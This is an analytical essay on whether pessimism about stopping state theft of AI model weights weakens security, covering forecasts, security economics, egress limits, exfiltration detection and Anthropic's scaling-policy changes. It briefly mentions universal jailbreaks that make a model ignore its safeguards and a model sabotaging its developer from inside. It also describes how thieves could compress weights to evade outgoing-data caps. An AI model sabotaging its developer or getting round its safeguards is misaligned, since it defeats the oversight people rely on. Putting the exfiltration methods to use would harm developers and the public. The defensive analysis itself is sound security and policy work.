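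The same forecast can therefore cause the theft or prevent it, depending on how its audience responds. Suppose a developer gives up whenever it hears a figure above 70%, and otherwise makes the high effort. If a trusted forecaster tells it 90%, it gives up and the forecast is correct. If the forecaster says 40%, it makes the high effort and that forecast is also correct. Similarly, the Last National Bank was sound until its depositors stopped believing it was, and then it failed.

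Another developer makes a high effort on security only when the forecast risk of theft is above 70%. A forecast of 90% then leads to a 40% risk, and a forecast of 40% leads to a 90% risk, so both forecasts are wrong. A better forecast for either developer is "90% with low effort, 40% with high effort", which is true however the developer responds. It also includes the fact a fatalist most needs to hear, that high effort lowers the risk.

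### How the belief could spread beyond one company

One developer's fatalism could also weaken other people's defences. The main routes are through equipment, attackers, rivals, staff and governments. Parts of these routes are well documented, but there is no good evidence that fatalism, rather than cost or competition, drives any of them.

A developer that doesn't expect to stop states from stealing its weights has little reason to ask chipmakers for secure hardware that might stop them. Without large customers asking for it, chipmakers have less reason to build it, and its absence then becomes another reason to think that SL5 is impossible. The tamper-proof module for weights that *AI Security Priorities* calls for, for example, still has to be designed. Brundage gives a simpler explanation for slow progress: companies do too little of this research because whoever pays for it shares the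 benefits with everyone else. He suggests tax credits for chipmakers, and wants governments to consider whether these features are available when they award contracts. Either measure would create a reason to build the hardware even if every developer were a fatalist.

The best-documented way is that weak security draws attackers who prefer easy targets. The thieves who took the F-35 plans got in through the less secure companies, and in November 2026 Britain's cyber agency found that most victims of the new AI-driven attacks had neglected basic security. A developer that gives up on stopping the best attackers, and lets its ordinary defences slip as well, should expect more attacks from less capable ones. This matters less for a top-priority operation, because a state that wants one company's unreleased model won't settle for another company's older one just because it is easier to steal.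 It is also unknown whether attackers notice that a developer has become fatalistic, though they can certainly test its defences.

It is well documented that AI companies face competitive pressure, but not that they copy their rivals' weaker security. According to Brundage, some companies admit that they can't yet stop sophisticated states but say they are working towards it, while others "don't even aspire" to. A company that sees a rival aim lower and suffer no visible harm may well decide that it can do the same. Published policies make such comparisons easy. In 2026, for example, rivals could see that Anthropic had dropped a standard understood to mean protection against states. It is conjecture that any of them has lowered its own standard in response.

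Fatalism could also weaken security by driving away staff, though this is even more speculative. People who have spent their careers defending against intelligence services might well leave a company whose leaders think the job is hopeless, and its defenses would then get worse. But there is no well-known case of this at a frontier developer, and the recent recruiting from US intelligence suggests the opposite. Strict security can also drive people out, which is Brundage's worry about researchers.

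Governments might spend their money elsewhere if the industry tells them that nobody can protect weights. Brundage mentions an argument that something like mutually assured destruction may be the best anyone can hope for. An official who accepted that argument would have more reason to pay for ways to threaten rival states than for secure data centres. Officials have shown little sign of giving up so far. American agencies publicly warned about the copying of models in September 2026, and the British government helps to test how well networks withstand AI attackers.

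### Do people protect less when they think protection is useless?

All of these routes rest on the assumption that people who think protection won't work do less of it. For decades, psychologists have studied "response efficacy", the belief that a protective act would reduce the danger. It is part of protection motivation theory, which holds that people who face a threat consider how bad and how likely it is, whether they could do anything about it, and how much money or effort that would take. A fatalist about weight theft sees a serious threat and thinks no protective measure would reduce it.

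The best experimental evidence comes mostly from health campaigns. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Each compared people who saw a frightening message about a danger with people who saw a milder message or none, and measured whether they intended to follow the advice or actually followed it. On average, the frightening messages worked better when they said that the recommended action was effective, with an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 when they didn't mention effectiveness. An effect of 0.35 would put the average person who saw the message ahead of about 64% of the comparison group, and 0.18 would put them ahead of about 57%.

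The messages that cast doubt on protection are more relevant to the charge against fatalism. One warned people that they could catch HIV even while using a condom. On average, such messages did not make people do less to protect themselves than if they had seen nothing, although some researchers had expected them to. Across 17 comparisons with 1,311 people, the effect was still positive at 0.23, and it did not differ significantly from the effect of saying nothing about effectiveness.

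That result counts against the idea that pessimism about protection reliably makes people give up, but it is imprecise enough that a sizeable effect in either direction would fit the data. The comparison is also mostly between different experiments, whose messages differed in other ways too. And a warning that condoms can fail is weaker than fatalism. It resembles a warning that even SL5 can fail, which could be true while SL5 is still well worth having.

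Research on information security mostly uses questionnaires that ask people whether they think a measure works and whether they intend to use it, then looks for a link between the answers. *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security Context* (Mayer, Kunz and Volkamer, 2017) reviewed this work and found a positive link between response efficacy (the belief that a measure works) and the intention to behave securely in every study it counted. The coefficients ranged from 0.06 to 0.31, where 0.1 counts as weak and 0.3 as medium. The review left out results that were not statistically significant, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is. Even at 0.31, if the coefficient were a simple correlation, the belief would account for only about a tenth of the differences between people's intentions.

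In two larger reviews, beliefs about efficacy mattered more than most other factors. Mou, Cohen and colleagues (2022) combined 92 studies in *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature*. The beliefs with the largest average effects on security behaviour were that a measure works and that one can carry it out. *Examining the differential effectiveness of fear appeals in information security management* (2023) drew on 383 studies and found that efficacy predicted people's motivation to protect themselves better than the threat did. The reviews overlap considerably, so they aren't fully independent confirmations.

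The 2023 review also found that people were much less motivated to protect themselves when they saw rewards in going without protection. Mayer and colleagues give the example of the time saved by skipping a security procedure. For a frontier developer, the reward is very large, because looser security lets its researchers work faster. Its leaders could neglect security for that reason, whatever they believed about the attackers.

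Two other studies looked at people who had more or less given up. Brian Stanton and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, interviewed 40 computer users for *Security Fatigue* (2016). Many were tired of security decisions, and some wondered how they could protect their data when large organisations kept failing to protect theirs. Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed 1,506 Americans for *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015) and classed 58% as resigned, meaning that these people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had accepted that they had little. Turow and Draper later called this "digital resignation". Both studies show that resignation about data is common, but neither was designed to measure how much protection people give up because of it.

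This evidence is only indirectly relevant to decisions about how to protect model weights, because nobody in these studies was setting a security budget for a company with intelligence services among its likely attackers. Most of the experiments were about health, and about half of the samples included people aged 18 to 22. Workplace studies tend to be about whether employees follow rules made by somebody else. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, by Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, drew on 95 papers about that question alone. Mou and colleagues also found that the links in protection motivation theory were generally weaker at work than in people's private lives.

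Fatalism might affect a company less than it would a person, because a company employs people whose job is to argue for security and has customers and regulators who expect it. But it might affect a company more if a few fatalistic leaders can overrule everyone else. The psychological research can't show which is more common.

Questionnaires can't show whether a developer's fatalism or its weak security came first. People who don't want to pay for protection have a motive to believe that it wouldn't work. If a developer's leaders decided against the expense and became fatalists afterwards, their fatalism is an excuse for weak security rather than its cause, and arguing them out of it might change their stated views but not their spending. An investigator would need the company's records to compare when its leaders formed their views about state attackers with when they approved or refused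 particular security measures.

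## What does protection buy if theft stays likely?

If security had to stop every thief to be worth paying for, a developer that expected to lose to an intelligence service might as well save its money. In 2023 Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put a version of this thought to Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic. Perhaps, Wiblin suggested, a developer could make the greatest effort in the history of computer security and only raise the cost of stealing its model to a billion dollars, which is "still peanuts to China". The effort might even give people false comfort. (Wiblin was playing devil's advocate. The exchange is in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025).)

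Karnofsky replied that security isn't "an all-or-nothing thing". When a theft is very hard, thieves have many chances to get it wrong. Several failures could delay them by months, and by then the developer might have a better model. A state that can steal weights also can't necessarily do so unnoticed, so it has to consider the consequences of getting caught. As for false comfort, Karnofsky expected that a company full of good security people who all said its model was unsafe would feel less secure than companies did at the time. He granted that a state might be able to take any weights within a week, undetected, whatever the defences, but he doubted it.

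Wiblin was right that a leading state could find a billion dollars, which is also RAND's upper figure for the budget of a top-priority operation. But such a state is shorter of usable software flaws than of money. Ladish explains in *AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights* that attackers rely on flaws that the software's makers haven't discovered. Each time attackers use one, they risk someone noticing and fixing it, and replacing it can take millions of dollars and a lot of skilled work. He thinks that advanced states can break into almost any target but must choose their targets carefully. A developer that is hard enough to rob therefore forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations and give up something else it wanted, though this helps little if the state wants the weights most.

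The penalty for being caught is the weakest part of Karnofsky's answer, because he was imagining a future system of rules that would include monitoring for stolen models and punishing the thief. No such system exists yet. His point about delay doesn't depend on new institutions and is easy to quantify.

### What delay is worth

Suppose thefts of a developer's weights happen at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance of going t years without a theft is then e^(−rt). The table compares a developer that averages one theft a year with one that has halved the rate.

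| | One theft a year | One theft every two years |
|---|---|---|
| No theft in the first six months | 61% | 78% |
| At least one theft within two years | 86% | 63% |

The better-protected developer has a much better chance of keeping a new model to itself for six months, even though theft within two years is likely for both developers. A forecaster asked only about two years would answer "probably" for both and miss this difference. If competitors are only a few months behind, six months could be most of the time that keeping the model secret is useful.

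Another measure of the benefit is how long a thief has the model before it is out of date. If that takes a year and r is the yearly rate of theft, the thief has the model for an average of 1 − (1 − e^(−r))/r years of that time, counting cases with no theft as zero. That is about 4.4 months at one theft a year and 2.6 months at half that rate. Halving the rate therefore cuts the thief's expected time with the model during that year by about 40%, even though the developer will probably lose the weights eventually.

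The value of delaying a theft depends on why people fear it. If they fear that a rival state will catch up in AI research, a delay of months matters, because an older model is much less useful to the rival. But a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out. Delay is less valuable in that case, although governments could use the time to prepare, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

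A constant rate is also a simplification, because real attacks tend to come in bursts, often after somebody finds a flaw in widely used software. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, cite several studies that found this pattern, and calculate that an organisation does better if it spends more when attacks pick up than if it sticks to a fixed plan. If the same average number of thefts came in bursts, quiet spells would be longer, and the chance of a safe six months would be somewhat higher than in the table. However, those studies were about ordinary attacks on many kinds of organisation, and a state that has chosen its target doesn't need to wait for a burst.

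### Limits on how much data can leave

Frontier weights are far larger than most secrets, so they take longer to steal. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, and about 93 days over one that carries 1 megabit a second. A developer can therefore slow a thief down by setting an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave the data centre in a given time.

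An egress limit works even if nobody knows how the thief got in. If only 10 gigabytes leave a building over its cables, nobody can have taken more than 10 gigabytes that way. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for hardware that physically enforces the cap, so that it holds even if every alarm fails. The standard also suggests ways to reduce how much data has to leave, such as keeping data-heavy work inside the protected area, or having a powerful model send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside then carry out.

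But customers need data to leave too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assumed that a popular model serves 100 million people a day and writes each of them ten pages. That is about 3 terabytes of text a day, nearly as much as the 3.6 terabytes they assumed for the weights. Sending that text would require a connection of about 280 megabits a second, and a thief with sole use of it could copy a terabyte in eight hours. Half an hour of speech for each customer would need nearly a thousand times as much capacity as the text. One megabit a second, however, is enough to send ten pages a day to 360,000 people, so it would be ample for a model that only the developer's own staff use.

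Ryan Greenblatt was more hopeful about public services in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He argued that all the text a developer's best model writes in its lifetime might take up only modestly more data than the model's weights. If customers wanted far more text than that, it would usually make financial sense for the developer to train a better model. He admitted the argument is weaker for cheaper models built to serve huge numbers of people. He gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft by any route except physically entering the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. Greenblatt says he isn't a security expert, so these estimates are an informed outsider's guesses.

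A cap on outgoing data is more useful when the developer can also spot stolen data within legitimate traffic. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) divide thefts by speed. Fast thefts are over before anybody can react, those that take days or weeks give the security team time to step in, and those that take months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. Their method re-runs a sample of the model's answers on a separate, trusted machine and flags those that the model should not have produced. A thief then has to accept a high risk of detection or go very slowly. For a terabyte of weights and about a terabyte of traffic a day, they estimate that avoiding detection would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200.

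That estimate comes from tests on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. It assumes that the thief has no other way to get the weights out, that the checking machine is trustworthy, and that nobody carries hardware out. Still, it is an upper limit on what any thief could do through that channel, however clever, and most security measures don't offer such a limit.

Compression weakens all of these limits because smaller files take less time to transfer. Brown and colleagues found that thieves could probably shrink weights much further than developers do for everyday use, since a thief doesn't need the compressed copy to run well immediately. They report compression of 16 to 100 times. A sixteenfold reduction would cut the 93 days at 1 megabit a second to about six, and the 200 days to about 13.

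The evidence for the lower figure is better than for the higher one. A 1.5-billion-parameter model lost only 1.6 points on a standard knowledge test after sixteenfold compression. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 after about tenfold compression, although the researchers put much less work into restoring it. The most extreme figures come from measuring how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, without fully testing what the restored model could do. Larger models seemed easier to compress by that measure, which is bad news for frontier developers if this holds.

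Slowing a thief down is useful only if the developer might notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds 39% of the time, and one who needs six days succeeds 94% of the time. If p is only 0.1%, the figure they use, the slow thief still succeeds 91% of the time. A tight cap therefore mostly just delays the theft if nobody is watching the traffic.

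Defenders can also use compression. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the result further, to less than 4% of the original size. If the popular model's text shrank as much, its connection would need to carry only about 11 megabits a second instead of 280, and sending a terabyte through it would take more than eight days instead of eight hours. They also tested a more drastic arrangement in which a large model only answers ten yes-or-no questions from a smaller one. Depending on the test, the smaller model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed but the large model could solve. On the easier tests, though, it did nearly as well by answering its own questions, so the large model added little there.

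Watermarks don't slow a thief down at all. Brown and colleagues put a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a particular copy was in use, so that a developer that later finds a stolen copy can tell where it came from. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the mark survived further training. They did not test whether somebody who set out to remove it could. A watermark could raise the price of being caught, because it would make a theft harder to deny, but only if an investigator gets to examine the stolen weights. A state that runs them in secret won't offer that chance. Watermarks are probably more useful against thieves who sell or publish what they take. (The same researchers had less success in making weights harder to compress. It raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10%.)

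### How much to spend

None of this tells a developer how much protection to buy. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out a well-known answer for companies in general. In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds against a company's present defences, and L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The company can spend an extra sum z, which lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v). It should choose the z that makes

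[v − S(z, v)]L − z

as large as possible. This is the expected loss that it avoids, minus what it pays. In practice it should go on spending until the next dollar saves only a dollar.

The answer depends on the shape of S, and Gordon and Loeb tried two shapes:

- A proportional curve, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, on which a given sum cuts the chance of success by the same proportion however vulnerable the company is.
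- A barrier curve, S = v^(αz + 1), on which spending works like adding more barriers of the kind that the company already has. If thieves get past one barrier half the time, they get past two a quarter of the time. If they get past one 95% of the time, they still get past two 90% of the time.

The parameters α and β measure how much protection the money buys. To see how much the shape of the curve matters, suppose L is $10 billion and z is measured in millions of dollars. On the proportional curve, suppose α is 0.01 and β is 1, so that the first $100 million halves the chance of success. The best amount to spend is then (√(αvL) − 1)/α. On the barrier curve, suppose α is 0.001, so that the first $1 billion adds one more barrier. The best amount to spend is then ln(1/(−αvL ln v))/(α ln v), or nothing if −αvL ln v is 1 or less. These values are illustrative, and nobody has published measurements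 of them for a frontier developer.

| | Attacks now succeed half the time | Attacks now succeed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional curve | Spend $607 million; success falls to 7% | Spend $875 million; success falls to 10% |
| Barrier curve | Spend $1.79 billion; success falls to 14% | Spend nothing; success stays at 95% |

The bottom right cell is the fatalist's most defensible case. A company that is almost certain to lose its information, and can only buy more of the protection that already fails, should keep its money. Some information really is this hard to protect, and Gordon and Loeb concluded that a company may do best to concentrate on information of middling vulnerability. Their example of highly vulnerable information is a company's attempt to sell one of its divisions. So many people inside and outside the company know about the sale that keeping it even moderately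 secret may be too expensive.

But the cell above has the same vulnerability and leads to the opposite advice. If spending reduces the risk proportionally, a company at 95% should spend more than a company at 50%. Its first million dollars would save about $94 million, compared with about $490,000 on the barrier curve. Near-certain theft therefore justifies low spending only if the company has also found that spending would do little to reduce the risk.

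How much protection helps when theft stays likely is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from one secret to another. The ideas behind a model can leak in conversation, but the weights can't. A developer can also add an egress limit, which slows a brilliant hacker as much as a mediocre one, instead of repeating a barrier that thieves already know how to beat. For theft over the network, the benefit therefore seems closer to proportional to the protection added, though an egress limit does nothing to stop a thief who walks out with the hardware.

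It would be a mistake to use Gordon and Loeb's model to cap spending on protecting frontier weights. On both curves in the model, the best spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, and people often quote this as a rule of thumb. But Gordon and Loeb say that their model isn't meant for national assets or for losses that could be catastrophic, and that a company that dislikes risk should spend more. They also hold the chance of an attack fixed, whereas a state chooses its targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits. The 37% limit then disappears, and it can make sense for a defender to spend up to its entire potential loss.

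### When small sums achieve nothing

Both curves fall smoothly, so even a little spending helps, but security spending may help only once it passes a threshold. Suppose that attacks succeed 90% of the time until the developer has spent $2 billion, and 30% of the time after that. With L at $10 billion, spending $2 billion reduces the expected loss by $6 billion, while spending $1.9 billion doesn't reduce it at all. If the threshold were $7 billion, the developer would do better to spend nothing on this kind of protection and use the money elsewhere.

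There are good reasons to expect some thresholds below which added protection does little. A thief needs only one way in, so closing nine of ten equally easy routes may hardly matter. A tighter egress limit that slows copying from 13 minutes to two hours doesn't help if the security team takes a day to respond. Gordon and Loeb left such cases out by assuming that the first dollar helps, though they note that with a large enough fixed cost the best choice is to spend nothing. In the 2022 model with a calculating attacker, the defender's best choice can jump from "all in" to "none" when its initial vulnerability changes.

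For a developer in this position, security would be all or nothing, contrary to Karnofsky's claim. A threshold could also mislead its leaders. If they had spent $1.9 billion and seen no improvement, they would seem to have excellent evidence that money doesn't help, even though another $100 million would cut the risk by two-thirds.

With several kinds of attacker, however, protection improves in steps, because stopping criminals costs much less than stopping a leading intelligence service. A developer that can't afford to stop the intelligence service still benefits from stopping the others, because theft by one state does less harm than theft by that state, three poorer ones and a criminal gang. The benefit shrinks if the first thief passes the weights on. The threshold for stopping the strongest attacker is therefore a reason not to stop partway between steps, but it doesn't make the lower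 steps worthless.

### The company's loss and everyone else's

L in these sums is the developer's own loss, which may be small. The developer still has its model after the theft, and few of its customers will switch to a copy held by a foreign intelligence service. If somebody uses the stolen model for a cyberattack or a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who have no connection with the company. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) points out that cyber theft in general harms outsiders as well as its victims, so companies can rationally spend less on security than would be best for society.

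The gap between what the company would spend and what is best for society can be very large. Suppose a theft costs the company $10 billion, as before, but costs everyone together $30 billion, and attacks now succeed 95% of the time. On the proportional curve, the company would spend $875 million, while the best sum for society is about $1.59 billion. On the barrier curve, the company would spend nothing, while the best sum for society is about $7.4 billion. That money would be well spent even though it would only lower the chance of a successful attack to 65%.

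The company in this example underspends on protection because most of the benefit goes to other people, not because of fatalism. It knows exactly how well protection works. Ladish expected something similar from real developers. He thought their own incentives might lead them to SL3, and a few of them to SL4, but were very unlikely to lead them to SL5.

Weak security is therefore poor evidence that a company's leaders have given up. One test is whether they spend more on security when the company has more to lose, say because a new law makes it pay for harm done with stolen weights. Leaders who believe in protection but bear only part of the loss should then spend more. A fatalist believes S equals v whatever the company spends, so no increase in L makes protection look worthwhile. The test can mislead, because on the barrier curve a company at 95% shouldn't spend anything until L passes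 about $20.5 billion, so leaders who aren't fatalists might also ignore a modest fine.

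## Has any developer lowered its security because it thought theft could not be prevented?

No frontier developer has publicly said that it protects its weights less because a state will steal them anyway. The closest case is Anthropic, which in February 2026 stopped promising to protect its future models against state attackers. Holden Karnofsky, who led that change, thought the company couldn't reach such protection in time without more or less halting its work. Anthropic has published its security aims, several revisions and its reasons for them, so outsiders can judge how much of this was fatalism.

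### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first policy of its kind, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the central promise that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable. When a model's capabilities crossed a defined threshold, Anthropic had to have a matching set of protections in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), or pause until it did.

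ASL-3 was for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its security standard was meant to stop most thieves, such as criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not a state that had singled out Anthropic. In October 2024 the company described the measures it was planning in a notice that is still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). Any employee who needed the weights would get only temporary access, after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools that worked without direct access to the weights. The security team would plant fake weights as bait for intruders and sweep the offices for listening devices.

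Williams and Freund say Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4, and they treat its security standard as equivalent to RAND's SL4. Karnofsky says people generally understood ASL-4 to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. It would apply once a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction, or could dramatically speed up AI research. By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years.

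The promise also had an escape clause. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its protections if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, or was about to. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic had therefore accepted competition as a reason for weaker protection well before it dropped ASL-4.

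### The insiders left out in May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect later that month, so it relaxed the standard shortly before having to meet it.

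Anthropic explained in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the danger didn't call for protection against these people. The company was worried about large numbers of users getting an unguarded model that could help them make weapons. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than through theft. Few employees were capable of stealing the weights, so they added little to the risk. The other danger that called for ASL-3, a model sabotaging the company from inside, doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

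This argument is weakest when an employee publishes the weights, because a single leak would give everyone an unguarded model. But it concerns what protection is needed, not whether theft can be prevented, so it is not a fatalist argument.

In a later account, Karnofsky describes confusion inside Anthropic about what ASL-3 required. Some people thought that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others never expected the standard to cover such employees, and he thinks the company probably met that narrower standard even without its limits on outgoing data. If he is right, Anthropic may have ruled out an aim that it couldn't reach by its deadline and also considered unnecessary. RAND expects SL3 on its own scale to stop insiders, so a company could meet the narrowed ASL-3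 and still fall short of SL3.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, sets out two lists of protections for each level of capability. The first list is what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the second is what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic kept ASL-3 on the list of measures it planned to take itself and put protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" on a separate list for the whole industry. The SL4-level protection would apply at two thresholds: when models could greatly help capable teams make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and when they could automate the work of large research teams. At the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself planned to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of dangerous uses. For automated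 research, it planned ambitious security research projects and much closer monitoring of its internal work. Anthropic said it would promote the measures on the industry list, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's official reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to build protections while the others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the whole field moved, and the more responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet.

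For weight theft, this argument has some force. If several developers have equally capable models and one model is poorly protected, a state can steal that one, so SL4 at a single company does little for the rest of the world. The argument is much weaker when one developer is well ahead, because a thief who wants the best model has to steal it from that developer. Anthropic made a separate promise for that case. If it is about to have a model that can automate research, and it is clear that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

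Anthropic also promises that if every relevant competitor has strong protections, it will match them, delaying its work if necessary. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if others didn't follow. Now it begins with weaker ones and raises them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

The difference could be large if everyone adopted the same rule. Suppose five developers each promise to meet SL4 once they have strong evidence that the other four do. If none meets it yet, none has a reason to go first, even though none would have a reason to stop once all five met it. The evidence would also be hard to get, because companies keep their defences secret. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether the condition holds.

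Williams and Freund found that Anthropic lowered none of its existing security measures in the rewrite and weakened only its commitment to stronger ones in the future. Whether this was fatalism therefore depends on why the company gave up an aim it hadn't yet reached.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky published an explanation on the day of the release, stressing that he was speaking for himself. He had worked on the policy full-time since January 2025 and had pushed for the change since February of that year. He has disclosed elsewhere that he has a financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei. That doesn't refute his arguments, but they favour the company's commercial interests and, through his family, his own.

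His central argument was that Anthropic had no plausible way to protect its weights from states within about two years, except by pausing AI development, possibly for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same. His example of the second option was offering models only in very limited settings.

In support, Karnofsky cites RAND's remark that nobody could yet reach SL5. But Anthropic moved SL4 to the industry list, and the remark doesn't show that SL4 was out of reach. For SL4, readers have only Karnofsky's well-informed judgement, which nobody outside the company can check.

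Karnofsky then argues that it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down alone. Slowing down might be worthwhile if the other developers did the same, but he doesn't expect them to. He thinks some companies not far behind would treat a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity. A pause wouldn't necessarily alarm governments into acting either, because of what he calls a "grey zone", in which a company can't show that a model is safe but also can't convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, after an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that a pause might be right in some future circumstances,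 but doesn't want Anthropic to promise one in advance.

Some of Karnofsky's reasons concern how an unreachable target affects the people who are supposed to reach it. Work towards ASL-3 had been urgent and focused. With ASL-4, the choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He thinks the promise to prevent theft was itself what discouraged people, which is the reverse of the critique of fatalism.

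He also says the old promise distorted judgements about risk. If Anthropic had announced that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. Staff were therefore under great pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed the thresholds, or that the protections were on track. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't believe that staff reached any unreasonable conclusions.

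There is some evidence that such judgements were becoming difficult. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that ruling this out depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing that threshold would not have required ASL-4 security. A company can make its findings more honest by removing their consequences or by letting outsiders make them. The new policy is cautious about using outsiders. It requires them to review Anthropic's risk assessments only at a very high level of capability, or in a few other cases, though Anthropic says it wants to begin sooner.

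Finally, Karnofsky doubts that weights deserved so much of the security team's attention. He thinks it was good that ASL-3 led the company to build up its security staff, but he is less sure it was good that it led the company to concentrate on a few measures, such as limits on outgoing data. He worries that this left too little effort for the many unglamorous improvements that protect a company against all sorts of attacks. He says he now better understands how hard it is to keep weights from the strongest attackers, and that this affects what he thinks is most worth doing.

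That last remark is the nearest Karnofsky comes to fatalism, because he treats the difficulty of stopping a theft as a reason to put less emphasis on stopping it. But he wants to put that effort into other security work, which would also hinder many thieves. His main argument isn't fatalistic, because if a pause would make strong protection possible, then theft depends on what the developer does. He opposes a pause because he thinks it would mean giving up too much.

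The history also suggests that pessimism about preventing theft by states wasn't enough to produce the change. When Karnofsky helped promote such policies in 2023, he already thought state-proof security was unachievable if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the commitment anyway, because he wanted agreement that such security was desirable and expected companies to work towards it and revise their plans later. He hadn't expected people to treat the policy as a promise to act alone, or that it would be so hard to change. He had also hoped for regulation that would bind everybody.

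### What critics say about the change

Much of the early criticism was about trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had repeatedly assured him that the policy was binding.

Karnofsky treats weak political support for slowing AI as a fact that Anthropic has to adapt to. MalcolmMcLeod, a commenter on his post, objected that this support depends partly on what developers say. If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the public that a pause was possible and desirable, more people might support one. When a leading developer says that others won't slow down, it gives everyone a reason not to, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

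The commenter is probably right that developers have some influence, since governments and journalists pay attention to them, but it's unclear how much. A pause would also need competitors to respect it, including some in other countries, and a speech from Anthropic wouldn't guarantee that. Karnofsky did consider the effect on governments. He thought they might dismiss the industry's recommendations as empty talk, or conclude that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation, and he considered both conclusions largely true.

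The official argument relies on a distinction between responsible and irresponsible developers, which a different commenter questioned. Caution depends on how a company behaves, so a cautious company that speeds up to match a reckless one may no longer be cautious. If Anthropic stays in the race with defences at about the same level as its competitors', a state has one more place to steal a leading model. The company's other safety work would have to outweigh that added risk.

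Williams and Freund worry that some of the many companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything in return. They also regret the loss of the pause commitment, because a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a report that admits high risk while defending a release won't get the same reaction. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Their view of the rewrite improved as they studied it, partly because they prefer openness about constraints to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

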